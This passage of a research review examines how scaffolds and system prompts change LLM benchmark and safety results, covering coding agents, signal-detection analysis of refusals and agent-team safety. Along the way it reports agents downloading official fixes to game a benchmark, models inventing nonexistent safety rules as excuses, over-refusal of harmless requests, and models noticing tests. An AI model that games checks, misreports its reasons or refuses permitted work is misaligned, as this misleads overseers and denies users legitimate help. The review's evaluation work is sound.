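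These differences are correlations, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge, because the builders chose the techniques themselves. A strong builder may pick better techniques and also write better code elsewhere. For example, scaffolds that answered more questions by code tended to score higher (r = 0.72). But a scaffold by GPT-5.5 that answered 78% of the questions by code scored 87%, while one by GPT-5.4-mini that answered 75% by code scored 75%. Similarly, the seven scaffolds with a verification step might have done badly for other reasons. A factorial experiment on a finished scaffold would show what each technique does.

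Scaffolds were less useful for a stronger model. Five of the builders also made scaffolds for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 76.1% by itself. The scaffolds raised its average by 11 points, but 96% of that gain came from the set of questions that code could answer most easily. The scaffold lowered its score in nine of 20 combinations of builder and question set, which never happened in the matching tests with GPT-5.4-mini.

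Qian and colleagues describe a "headroom law": scaffolds help most where the model has most room to improve (r = 0.75). Some of that correlation arises because both the room for improvement and the gain are calculated from the model's original score. If a scaffold used code to answer every question and always scored 87%, the correlation would be perfect regardless of the model's ability. The drops in Gemini's scores are better evidence that scaffolds can make a strong model perform worse.

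### Simple and elaborate scaffolds for software

A model needs some way to read files and run commands to repair a large program. The dispute is about how much an elaborate scaffold adds beyond these basic tools. mini-SWE-agent, the usual simple baseline, gives the model little more than a command line. Products such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode use much longer instructions, and most add special tools for editing files or shorten the conversation when it gets too long.

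Simple methods did surprisingly well in early comparisons. In 2024, researchers at Princeton found that retrying could match elaborate agents on short coding problems at lower cost. That same year, a program called Agentless, which followed a fixed sequence of finding the fault, writing a repair and checking it, beat open-source agents that chose their own actions. These results are now out of date because both the models and the products have changed greatly.

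Recent leaderboards seem to favour elaborate scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) notes that GPT-5 scored 33.9% on a test of command-line work with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% with Codex. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026; a harness is a scaffold) cites larger gaps from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small set of software tasks with SWE-agent, which is designed for such tasks, and 34% with a general-purpose scaffold. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a good scaffold can improve performance by about 20%, and that scaffolds matter as much as the choice of model.

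The leaderboard gaps are hard to interpret because most come from single runs and because a poor connection between the scaffold and the test can greatly lower a score. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes a study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, published by the evaluator METR in February 2026, made a more careful comparison of the two products with METR's usual general-purpose scaffolds. METR's scaffold for Claude Opus 4.5 was a simple loop of acting and reading the result. Its scaffold for GPT-5 was more complicated than Codex, because it made extra calls to the model to propose and rate several actions before each step. METR compared time horizons, meaning how long a human expert takes on tasks that the agent completes half the time. When METR recalculated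 the results on many random resamples of the data, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of resamples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The main reason for caution about METR's result is that people usually work alongside these products, while METR tested them without a user. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though nobody was there to reply. METR also had a stake in the result, since it was defending its own scaffolds against critics. But it checked for errors that put the products at a disadvantage, corrected some of their scores, and gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, which barely changed its result.

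### Scaffold swaps and plain reruns

An unchanged agent run twice on the same tasks solves different ones each time. Liu and Han therefore compared changing the scaffold with rerunning the same one, using seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks of a standard software benchmark, a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%.

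No scaffold was best overall. On 445 easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to 1.2. They are equivalent on average to within 2 points by the test described earlier, although the gap between them could be larger for individual models.

Some combinations of model and scaffold did differ. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds, probably because it didn't prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. This happened in 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, but less than 2 points higher on the easier ones.

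Other controlled comparisons agree that elaborate scaffolds have no general advantage:

- *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. The best and worst scaffolds differed by less than 2 points for two of the models and by 7.5 for the third and weakest, called Inkling. The scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in results, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. These shares would probably be larger on harder tasks, because most scores were above 90%.
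- *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared three scaffolds with mini-SWE-agent, using four models and 58 sequences of coding requests. Five of the 12 differences clearly favoured mini-SWE-agent and none clearly favoured the alternative. The test restarted the scaffolds for every request, so they couldn't benefit from remembering earlier ones.
- Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, but *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also reports that the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

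Results are also mixed for agents that do other kinds of computer work. Liu and Han found that the three scaffolds were within 2 points of one another on spreadsheet tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that, in simulated customer service, ReAct was the worst of four scaffolds for all three models, and changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points, though that was only four tasks out of 15.

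Tools that give a model information it lacks can also raise scores for the wrong reason, by giving it the answer. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had internet access, and in 71% of attempts with the DeepSeek and Qwen models they downloaded the official repair. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access.

### Which parts of a coding scaffold help

Two scaffolds can tie even though some of their parts help and others do harm. Hu, Zhang and colleagues looked for such parts by starting with mini-SWE-agent and adding one part at a time. In each of the 200 tasks, the model had to write an entire program that behaves like an existing one.

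| Part added | Change with Qwen3.7-Max | Change with DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for finding, reading and editing files | +4.6 points | +3.5 points |
| Helper agents designed for this task | +5.9 points | +4.5 points |
| Helper agents for general software work | Lower score | Lower score |
| Shortening the conversation | −4.9 points | −3.9 points |
| All the parts together | +7.4 points | +6.2 points |

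The most informative comparison is between the general and specialised helper agents. Both let the model delegate work to copies of itself, so both add extra calls and divide the labour. The general helpers had roles such as architect and tester. The specialised ones studied the existing program's behaviour, compared its output with the new program's, and reviewed the result before submission. With DeepSeek, the general helpers read about two-thirds more tokens than the specialised ones and still lowered the score. Extra computation therefore can't explain the specialised helpers' advantage, which seems to come from knowledge of the task.

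The general helpers were an imperfect placebo because their instructions may have hurt performance on this task. Hu, Zhang and colleagues also designed the specialised helpers for the benchmark they tested them on, and did not rerun the unchanged scaffold to measure noise. Still, the results agreed across two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Shortening the conversation probably did harm by deleting requirements the model needed later. A model with a smaller context window might need shortening to finish the task at all, so the result doesn't show that shortening is always a mistake.

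### When a technique helps one model and hurts another

A technique's effect can depend on the model, just as the effect of one part of a scaffold can depend on another part. The same prompt might even help one model and harm another.

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) reports such a reversal and calls it the "Prompting Inversion". Khan compared an ordinary step-by-step prompt with a stricter one, Sculpting, which told the model to use only the numbers in the problem and no outside common sense. The results below are for school mathematics problems.

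| Model | Problems | Bare question | Step by step | Sculpting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.00% | 96.36% | 94.00% |

Khan's explanation is that the rules stop a moderately capable model from making unjustified assumptions but make a strong one read too literally. For example, GPT-5 with Sculpting misread "two times older" as three times the age.

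The GPT-5 half of this reversal is more certain than the GPT-4o half. With GPT-4o, Sculpting led by four problems. Even if the prompts disagreed on only those four, the exact p-value would be 0.125. With GPT-5, Sculpting made 79 errors on the full set and the step-by-step prompt made 48. If the prompts had no errors in common, they would disagree on 127 problems, and the p-value would be below 0.01. Any shared errors would lower it further.

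The interaction is the gain with GPT-4o minus the gain with GPT-5, or 4.0 − (−2.4) = 6.4 points. Its 95% margin of error is roughly 4 to 6.4 points, depending on how many questions the model missed under both prompts, so the interaction is probably real but could be small. Scoring may also have exaggerated the gain with GPT-4o. The Sculpting prompt included an instruction to label the final answer, and the scoring program looked for that label first. If it found neither a label nor a boxed answer, it took the last number in the response, which isn't always the answer. One of the GPT-4o responses that Khan gives as an example of step-by-step prompting failing reaches the right total.

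The study used one benchmark and one company's models, and ran each prompt once. But other interactions make the general idea plausible. When Liu and Han turned off the reasoning of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two scaffolds.

A model's strength alone doesn't predict whether it will benefit from a more elaborate scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites Harness-Bench, a study that found weaker models are more sensitive to the choice of scaffold. Hu, Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in ordinary software repairs, where OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from 6 points with an older Qwen model to 2.7 with the newest. But when models had to write whole programs, only the newest ones consistently benefited from OpenCode. An elaborate scaffold may make up for a model's weakness on familiar tasks, but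 the model may need to be strong to use it at all on harder ones.

### How long a result lasts

The time a finding stays valid varies and can be very short. On one leaderboard that Hu, Zhang and colleagues analysed, the OpenHands scaffold led mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet, released three months later. In Liu and Han's tests on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode solved three fewer than mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but six or seven more with the version that replaced that model. The three-task gap is small enough to be noise, so these tests are only weak evidence of a reversal, but they give no reason to assume that a result carries over to a model's next version.

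Scaffolds change even faster than models. Liu and Han cite a study that found popular scaffolds issue more than two releases a day. Over 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold, token use nearly doubled, while the score with a fixed model did not significantly improve. A test therefore needs to record both the model and scaffold versions.

How long a benefit lasts probably depends on what the ingredient supplies. Reasoning triggers lost most of their value once models began to reason without them. The worked example for OpenSeesPy could also become unnecessary if a newer model learns the program during training. Access to this week's timetable will stay useful for longer, because no model can learn it in advance. When a new model comes out, the easiest useful check is to run it without the ingredient. If it succeeds just as often, the ingredient is no longer worth including.

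## Testing claims that a scaffold makes a system safer

The methods described so far also apply to safety, but safety is harder to measure than accuracy, partly because serious failures are rare. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) calculated that 500 cases per condition give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of safe responses from 90% to about 84%. But if a model does something dangerous in only one case out of 1,000 and a scaffold doubles that rate, an 80% chance of detecting the increase requires about 23,500 cases per condition. Even if 500 cases produce no failures, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%, or six failures a day in a system that handles 1,000 requests a day.

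Benchmarks also differ in what they count as "safe", which can mean refusing a request, giving a true answer or admitting that a passage doesn't contain the answer. One of Gringras's benchmarks combines 125 requests that a model should refuse with 375 that it should answer. A model that never refused anything would score 75%, slightly more than the 74.5% that the tested models averaged.

A scaffold can also reduce forbidden actions by making an agent do less, which leaves more legitimate tasks unfinished. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) measures both outcomes by pairing every risky office task with a legitimate version. In one pair, a supervisor asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400. A notice lowering the supervisor's limit to 50,000 is already in force in the risky version but takes effect later in the legitimate one. GPT-6 Astra avoided forbidden actions in 99.1% of risky runs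 but left 15.8% of the legitimate tasks unfinished. Seed 2.1 Pro finished 95.7% of the legitimate tasks but took forbidden actions in 16.8% of the risky runs.

Finally, the model may detect that it is being tested. Gringras cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for evidence that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A scaffold could make this easier. For example, a critic instructed to look for bias gives the model a strong hint about what the question measures, so the better score may not carry over to ordinary users.

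### Safety instructions: better judgement or more refusals?

The simplest way to try to make a system safer is to add a few sentences to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. This usually makes the model refuse dangerous requests more often. But it may just be refusing all kinds of requests more often, without having become any better at recognising danger.

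Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception and memory, separates the two explanations. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

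In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a safety prompt raised one model's refusals of unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5%, but it also raised refusals of safe requests from 13.2% to 24.0%. This means d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones, rose from 1.34 to 1.50, while c, which is lower when the model is more inclined to refuse, fell from 0.44 to −0.04. If the prompt had raised refusals of safe requests to 24.0% without changing d′, the model would have refused about 74% of unsafe requests. A greater general tendency to refuse therefore accounts for about 15 of the 19.5 points gained. The rest could be chance, because the test had only 450 requests.

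Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found the same pattern with 13 models and 72 system prompts. Each prompt had one priority, such as refusing unsafe requests, answering directly or asking for clarification. Every model refused more readily with the "refuse" prompts (average c of 0.30) than with the "answer" prompts (0.55). For a model with a d′ of 2.4, which is about average, that shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. More explicit instructions also lowered c, from 0.51 to 0.36, but hardly changed d′ (2.36 to 2.41, p = 0.14).

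The evidence for the strongest models is thin, because this analysis includes only 28 to 30 responses from each of the three leading commercial models. An automated judge classified the responses and agreed with a human rater on only 69% of the 105 the rater checked. The method also scores all non-refusals the same way, so a model that asks why someone wants to know about poisons gets the same score as one that explains how to use them. This might be why prompts that asked models to seek clarification had a slightly lower d′ than prompts that asked for direct answers.

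Safety prompts also made some models less useful in other trials. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that a safety prompt made all three models tested safer against requests whose harmful purpose only emerges from a long text. But with the prompt, GPT-5.2 refused 13.3% of harmless, sensitive-sounding requests, up from 2.3%, and GPT-oss-20b refused 11.7%, up from 4.7%. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), some models did moderately worse with the safety prompt on versions of the tasks without the safety risk.

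The benefits for agents seem modest. In *SafePro* (2026), a safety prompt reduced the rate of unsafe behaviour by 5 to 10% with three models on 100 professional tasks, but the rate stayed high. Zhao and Lin tested whether naming the required checks in the request makes agents safer. Safety rose by 0.3 points when the agent had to look up one record and by 2.3 points when it had to combine several, but both confidence intervals include zero. Four of the six models were already close to perfect, so the test could not have shown much improvement.

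The choice of control matters here too. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) compared a warning prompt with a "trust" prompt, and most models took fewer unsafe actions with the warning. Without a neutral prompt, we can't tell whether the warning reduced unsafe actions or the trust prompt increased them. *Mind the GAP* (2026) has a better design. It adds a safety instruction, an instruction to use tools freely, or nothing to the end of the same agent prompt. A fourth version with equally long advice on a neutral topic, such as layout, would show whether the safety content matters.

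Prompts that don't mention safety can also affect it. *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (2026) found that telling chatbots to validate users strongly lowered their safety scores, while a moderately supportive prompt did not. When a user who was drinking alone asked how to hide the bottles from family, several models gave step-by-step instructions.

Safety wording can produce refusals that have nothing to do with safety. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026), tools failed for technical reasons, and a safety-focused system prompt made all four models more likely to give a nonexistent safety or privacy rule as the reason. There were only 15 such responses with the safety prompt, but a researcher counting refusals would have scored all of them as safe behaviour.

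### Three scaffolds on four benchmarks

Gringras tested whether a bare model's safety scores still hold when the model runs inside a scaffold. The six models, all in their February 2026 versions, were Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. They answered the same questions in four ways:

- Direct: the model answers in one call.
- ReAct: the model has up to five rounds of reasoning and tool use, with a calculator, a notepad and a tool for searching the prompt.
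- Critic: another copy of the model checks the answer for danger, bias, sycophancy and factual errors, and the original copy may revise it once.
- Map-reduce: the model splits the question into sub-questions, a separate call (a "worker") answers each one, and a final call combines the answers.

The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about short passages, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. Gringras combined XSTest and OR-Bench into a third benchmark, which tests whether a model refuses the right requests. The fourth measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It asks for an opinion after the user has expressed one and counts an answer as safe if it doesn't side with the user, so a model that independently shares the user's opinion would count as sycophantic.

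Gringras preregistered the main hypotheses and an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points, then analysed 60,112 responses. On average, 75.9% of responses were safe with direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Both scaffolds were equivalent to direct calls within the margin. With map-reduce, 68.6% were safe, which is 7.3 points lower than with direct calls (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe response for every 14 questions.

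The separate benchmarks tell us more than these averages. The table shows the direct score and each scaffold's change from it in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (bias) | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusals) | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |

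The critic's small average effect combines a large loss on bias with a gain on misconceptions. Of the eight ReAct and critic results, only four are equivalent to direct calls within 2 points. The average also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Without BBQ, the critic would be about 2.3 points ahead of direct calls instead of 0.8 behind.

The critic's loss on BBQ is another case of trading one error for another. Some BBQ passages don't contain the answer, and the model should say so. On these, the critic raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6%. But when the passage did contain the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The check for bias seems to have made models less likely to name anyone, even when the passage identified the person.

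Gringras then tested whether the extra calls or the wording caused such changes. Three scaffolds each made four calls and differed only in the strength of the instruction to look for bias. The mildest instruction changed BBQ scores by less than 4 points in all six models. The strongest lowered them in all six, by 2.3 to 22.0 points. A strong instruction to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six, by 0.4 to 18.7 points.

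The number of calls stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the wording itself has an effect, which can help or harm. The extra calls may still matter for some models. Llama 4, which had the 18.7-point gain on TruthfulQA, had already gained 10.3 points with the mildest version. Gringras also notes that the instructions may work by asking for a stricter decision rather than by making the model think about bias or misconceptions in particular.

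### Restoring the missing answer options

Much of the fall with map-reduce may come from the test format. BBQ and TruthfulQA are multiple-choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. In a sample of map-reduce runs, Gringras found signs of the options in half of the inputs to the splitting step but in only 8 of 423 inputs to workers. The final call received the full question again, but it had to choose an option using answers from workers that usually hadn't received the options.

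Gringras tested this explanation with an additive study, giving every worker the options and telling it to consider them. Five models each answered 100 questions from BBQ and 100 from TruthfulQA.

| Model | Safe answers out of 200: direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
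| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or about 60%. The missing options therefore probably explain most of the loss on these two benchmarks, but not in every model. The workers also received a new instruction, so separating the two effects would require a test that gave them the options without the instruction.

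Longer reasoning is unlikely to have caused the loss. On a similar set of 200 questions, Gringras asked models to reason step by step without splitting the question. Their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered scores by 5.5 to 30.0 points.

The 7.3-point fall is real for anyone who runs these benchmarks through this scaffold, but it doesn't show that map-reduce makes models less safe in general, because ordinary users rarely give a model a list of answers to choose from. The finding is more worrying as an example of how a scaffold can lose information without anyone noticing. If the missing text had been a patient's allergies instead of four answer options, the workers' advice could have been dangerous.

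Even the gain on refusals is not clearly an improvement. With map-reduce, GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 37.1% of safe requests, down from 57.1%, but Llama 4 refused 83.2% of unsafe requests, down from 94.4%. Three-quarters of the requests in this benchmark are safe, so a general shift towards answering raises the score.

### Opposite effects and unstable scores

Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by less than half a point, but individual models changed much more, and in opposite directions. Opus 4.6 avoided siding with the user in 49.0% of cases with direct calls and 32.2% with map-reduce, while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. With about 500 questions per model, chance can't explain changes this large. Llama 4 was still slightly more sycophantic than Opus under map-reduce.

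One possible explanation is that the sub-questions only sometimes pass on the user's opinions. About half of Opus's sets of sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, compared with a quarter of Llama 4's. Opus avoided siding with the user 18.7% of the time when its sub-questions mentioned the user's views and 46.0% of the time when they didn't. For Llama 4, the figures were 12.4% and 35.8%. Gringras found this pattern after seeing the results, and the questions whose sub-questions mentioned the user's views may have differed in other ways. Deleting the opinions from the sub-questions would test this explanation directly.

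Question format made more difference than ReAct or the critic did on average. Gringras gave five models the same questions with and without answer options. Without options, the share of safe answers rose by 19.6 points on sycophancy, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 4.8 on BBQ, while accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 9.2 points. The format also changed which model looked least sycophantic. With options, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and Opus 42.1%, but without them Opus scored 75.0% and GPT-5.2 60.0%. These gaps also reflect a difference in scoring, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open-ended ones.

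Scoring refusals was especially difficult. An earlier version of the study identified refusals by searching for keywords, although the preregistered plan was to have a model judge them. The two methods agreed poorly (κ = 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, one measure of how DeepSeek handled borderline requests fell by 14.2 points under the keyword method but rose by 3.6 under the model judge. Gringras attributes the errors to long agent-style reasoning, which the keyword method misclassified as partial compliance.

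The study has several other limitations. Its benchmarks are only proxies for serious risks, and none tests whether a model would deceive its developers or assist a cyberattack. The scaffolds were simple, and ReAct had no access to outside information. Models used a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs, so most were little more than a direct call with a different prompt. A configuration error also limited the scaffolds to 1,024 tokens of output per call instead of the planned 2,048, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

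Opus 4.6 was also the main model Gringras used to build the testing software, so the prompts and scoring rules may suit it better than the other models. Without Opus, the fall with map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points, and the small effects of ReAct and the critic are no longer statistically significant. The main finding holds, but this check can't detect subtler advantages. Gringras recommends that another team repeat the study with software built with a different model.

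### Safety in teams of agents

Gringras's critic reviewed answers to short questions. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied why a team of agents building something together can be less safe than one agent running the same model. In their main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14.

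The standard team had a manager and eight programmers, each of whom wrote one part of the program. Srinivasan and colleagues tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs per condition. Programs written by teams of Claude Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than those written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, agents built a program to recommend news articles, and the most viewed articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, so a model's result on one task did not predict its result on the other.

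They then tried several changes to the team. The table shows each change's average gain in safety score over the standard team, across all five models.

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for the whole team | +12.5 pp (not significant) | +4.3 pp |
| Safety document, which the manager writes before dividing up the work | +15.2 pp | +5.3 pp |
| Safety lead, a programmer who is responsible for the safety of the whole program and may edit any file | +26.4 pp | +1.5 pp (not significant) |
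| Document and lead together | +31.8 pp | +8.5 pp |
| A single agent instead of a team | +24.1 pp | +12.4 pp |

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to focus on safety. Group chat helped only some models. The document and the lead each helped inconsistently on their own. Together they brought the team close to the single agent's score in most cases, although Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind on the news task.

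The standard team and the versions with the document, the lead, or both form a small factorial experiment. On the sepsis task, the main effect is 21.5 points for the lead and 10.3 for the document. On the news task, the document has the larger effect, at about 6 points compared with about 2 for the lead. Two tasks are too few to tell which would matter more on another task.

These comparisons rule out some common factors. Reviews also add calls and further attempts, so extra computation alone can't explain the benefit of a lead. Talk of safety can't explain it either, because instructions that made every programmer personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not close the gap on the sepsis task. The benefit seems to come from giving that responsibility to one agent. Srinivasan and colleagues report what each version cost but did not equalise the budgets, so computation may still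 play a smaller role.

They explain the gap by diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent did each of three things: test the finished program, notice that it was missing sepsis cases, and try to fix it. Adjusting for these behaviours reduced the single agent's advantage on sepsis from 24.1 points to 3.9. On news, it reduced the advantage only from 12.4 to 10.4, so something else must account for most of the news gap.

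Even the sepsis result is weaker than it looks. The researchers randomly assigned the type of team but not the three behaviours, so the adjustment can't prove that the behaviours caused the difference. Sonnet also had the number of cases each program had missed before it read the transcripts. It had to support each label with a quotation, but that number could still have influenced its labels.

The safety score has the same problem as a refusal rate. A higher score may mean only that the program treats more people, not that it is better at recognising sepsis. A program that treated every patient would catch every sepsis case, at $4,000 per patient. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that the safety document works by making agents more cautious. To separate caution from skill, they could calculate d′ for each program from the shares of patients with and without sepsis that it treats.

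In a third test, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical projects such as evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above a single agent's. But the analysis left out runs that produced no proposal, up to 124 of 150 in one condition. If an agent wrote nothing because it refused to help, the analysis excluded what may have been the safest response.

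The study tested only Claude models, on tasks where earlier work had already found a safety gap, so teams running other models or doing other work may not have the same gap or respond to the same remedies. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study also lacks a placebo for the safety lead, such as a lead with the same power to edit every file but responsible for code quality instead of safety. That comparison would show whether the safety role matters or whether any agent in charge of the whole program would do as well.

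## Setting an evidence standard for safety-relevant scaffolds

The amount of evidence required depends on what people will do with a test's result. A company that relies on a poor test of a safety scaffold may remove a human check that it still needs, whereas a poor test of a mathematics prompt wastes some computing time. Psychologists have had written rules for approving treatments since the 1990s, and AI bodies now have guidance on testing safeguards.

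### How psychologists approve treatments

The best-known rules come from Division 12 of the American Psychological Association. According to Tolin and Hupp's *What Is Science-Based Therapy*, a treatment was labelled "well-established" only if at least two well-done randomised trials showed that it reduced symptoms more than a placebo or another active comparison. One well-designed study was enough for the lower grade of "probably efficacious", according to *Guidelines for Identifying Empirically Supported Treatments* (2015).

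In 1998, Chambless and Hollon chose the term "empirically supported" over the earlier "empirically validated", partly because "validated" could suggest that no further research was needed. They also set a separate grade, "efficacious and specific", for treatments that had outperformed a placebo or another treatment, not just no treatment.

The two-trial rule has a weakness, which is that it counts successes without asking how many trials failed. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and each trial has a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit. If researchers run 20 trials, the chance of at least two successes is

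1 − 0.975²⁰ − 20 × 0.025 × 0.975¹⁹ ≈ 9%

With 50 trials, the chance is 36%. Fifty trials of a therapy would take many years, but a researcher can often run 50 tests of a prompt in a day, so the rule would be far too lenient for AI.

*Empirically Supported Treatment* (Tolin, McKay and colleagues, 2015) proposed using systematic reviews of all the available studies instead. Its criteria also cover the quality of the studies, the outcomes, and the patients and settings. Division 12 adopted this framework, and the Society of Clinical Psychology's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three levels of recommendation: very strong, strong and weak. Division 12 also has a manual for applying the criteria to new treatments and to those already on its list.

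Rosen and Davison (2003), in *Psychology should list empirically supported principles of change*, argue that psychologists should list the principles that produce improvement instead of treatment packages. Their well-known example is "purple hat therapy", in which the patient wears a purple hat during exposure therapy. The package would keep beating placebos because exposure works, and its inventor could trademark it and sell training courses. Listing principles would also protect the field from this kind of commercial influence. Critics of EMDR regard its eye movements as a purple hat, although the evidence on them is mixed.

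Castonguay, Constantino and Beutler (2019) describe one attempt to write such a list, in which 12 teams reviewed the research and arrived at 61 principles. Most teams included people from different schools of therapy, which should reduce allegiance bias. But a therapist still has to turn a principle into a treatment, and the treatment can be bad even if the principle is good. It makes more sense to rate packages and also test what their unusual parts add.

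An invented example shows how these standards differ. In a scaffold called Tribunal, three copies of a model pose as judges, review each payment before an AI agent makes it, and vote on whether to block it. Two good studies find that Tribunal stops more forbidden payments than a placebo does, and three equally good studies find no benefit.

| Standard | Likely verdict on Tribunal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
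| Original two-trial rule | Accept | Two successful trials are enough |
| Tolin criteria | Weak recommendation at best | All five studies count, and so do the kinds of payments they covered |
| Rosen and Davison | Don't list Tribunal by name | The benefit may come from checking payments twice, with or without judges |

### What AI bodies ask for

Guidance for AI puts more emphasis on test conditions. Gringras recommends evaluating the model, prompt and scaffold as one combination, and retesting when the scaffold's structure or review instructions change. Auditors should also trace whether safety-critical instructions reach every model call. A small pilot by Gringras shows that scaffolds with the same name can have very different effects. On the same 50 bias questions with the same model, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points, while one built with the LangChain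 toolkit, which showed every worker the original question, lowered it by only 4.

Two of Gringras's other proposals are harder to justify as rules for everyone. One would require developers to use a scaffold like map-reduce to test every model meant for agents, and the other would require them to run every safety benchmark with and without answer options. A company whose agent never splits up tasks or answers multiple-choice questions would learn more by spending that money on tests of its own product.

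The UK government's AI Security Institute focuses on safeguards against misuse, such as filters that stop people from getting help with cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and preferably who might try to get past them.
2. List the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they work, testing them together or one at a time.
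4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The AI Security Institute wants outsiders to gather or review some of the evidence. In separate guidance, it notes that a new agent framework can let users get new capabilities from an existing model. A safeguard may therefore need a new test even if its developer has changed nothing.

A developer can present this evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case for misuse safeguards. A safety case makes it easier to see what the developer is relying on. For example, if the argument depends on a critic stopping 90% of dangerous actions, a reader can look for the test that produced that figure.

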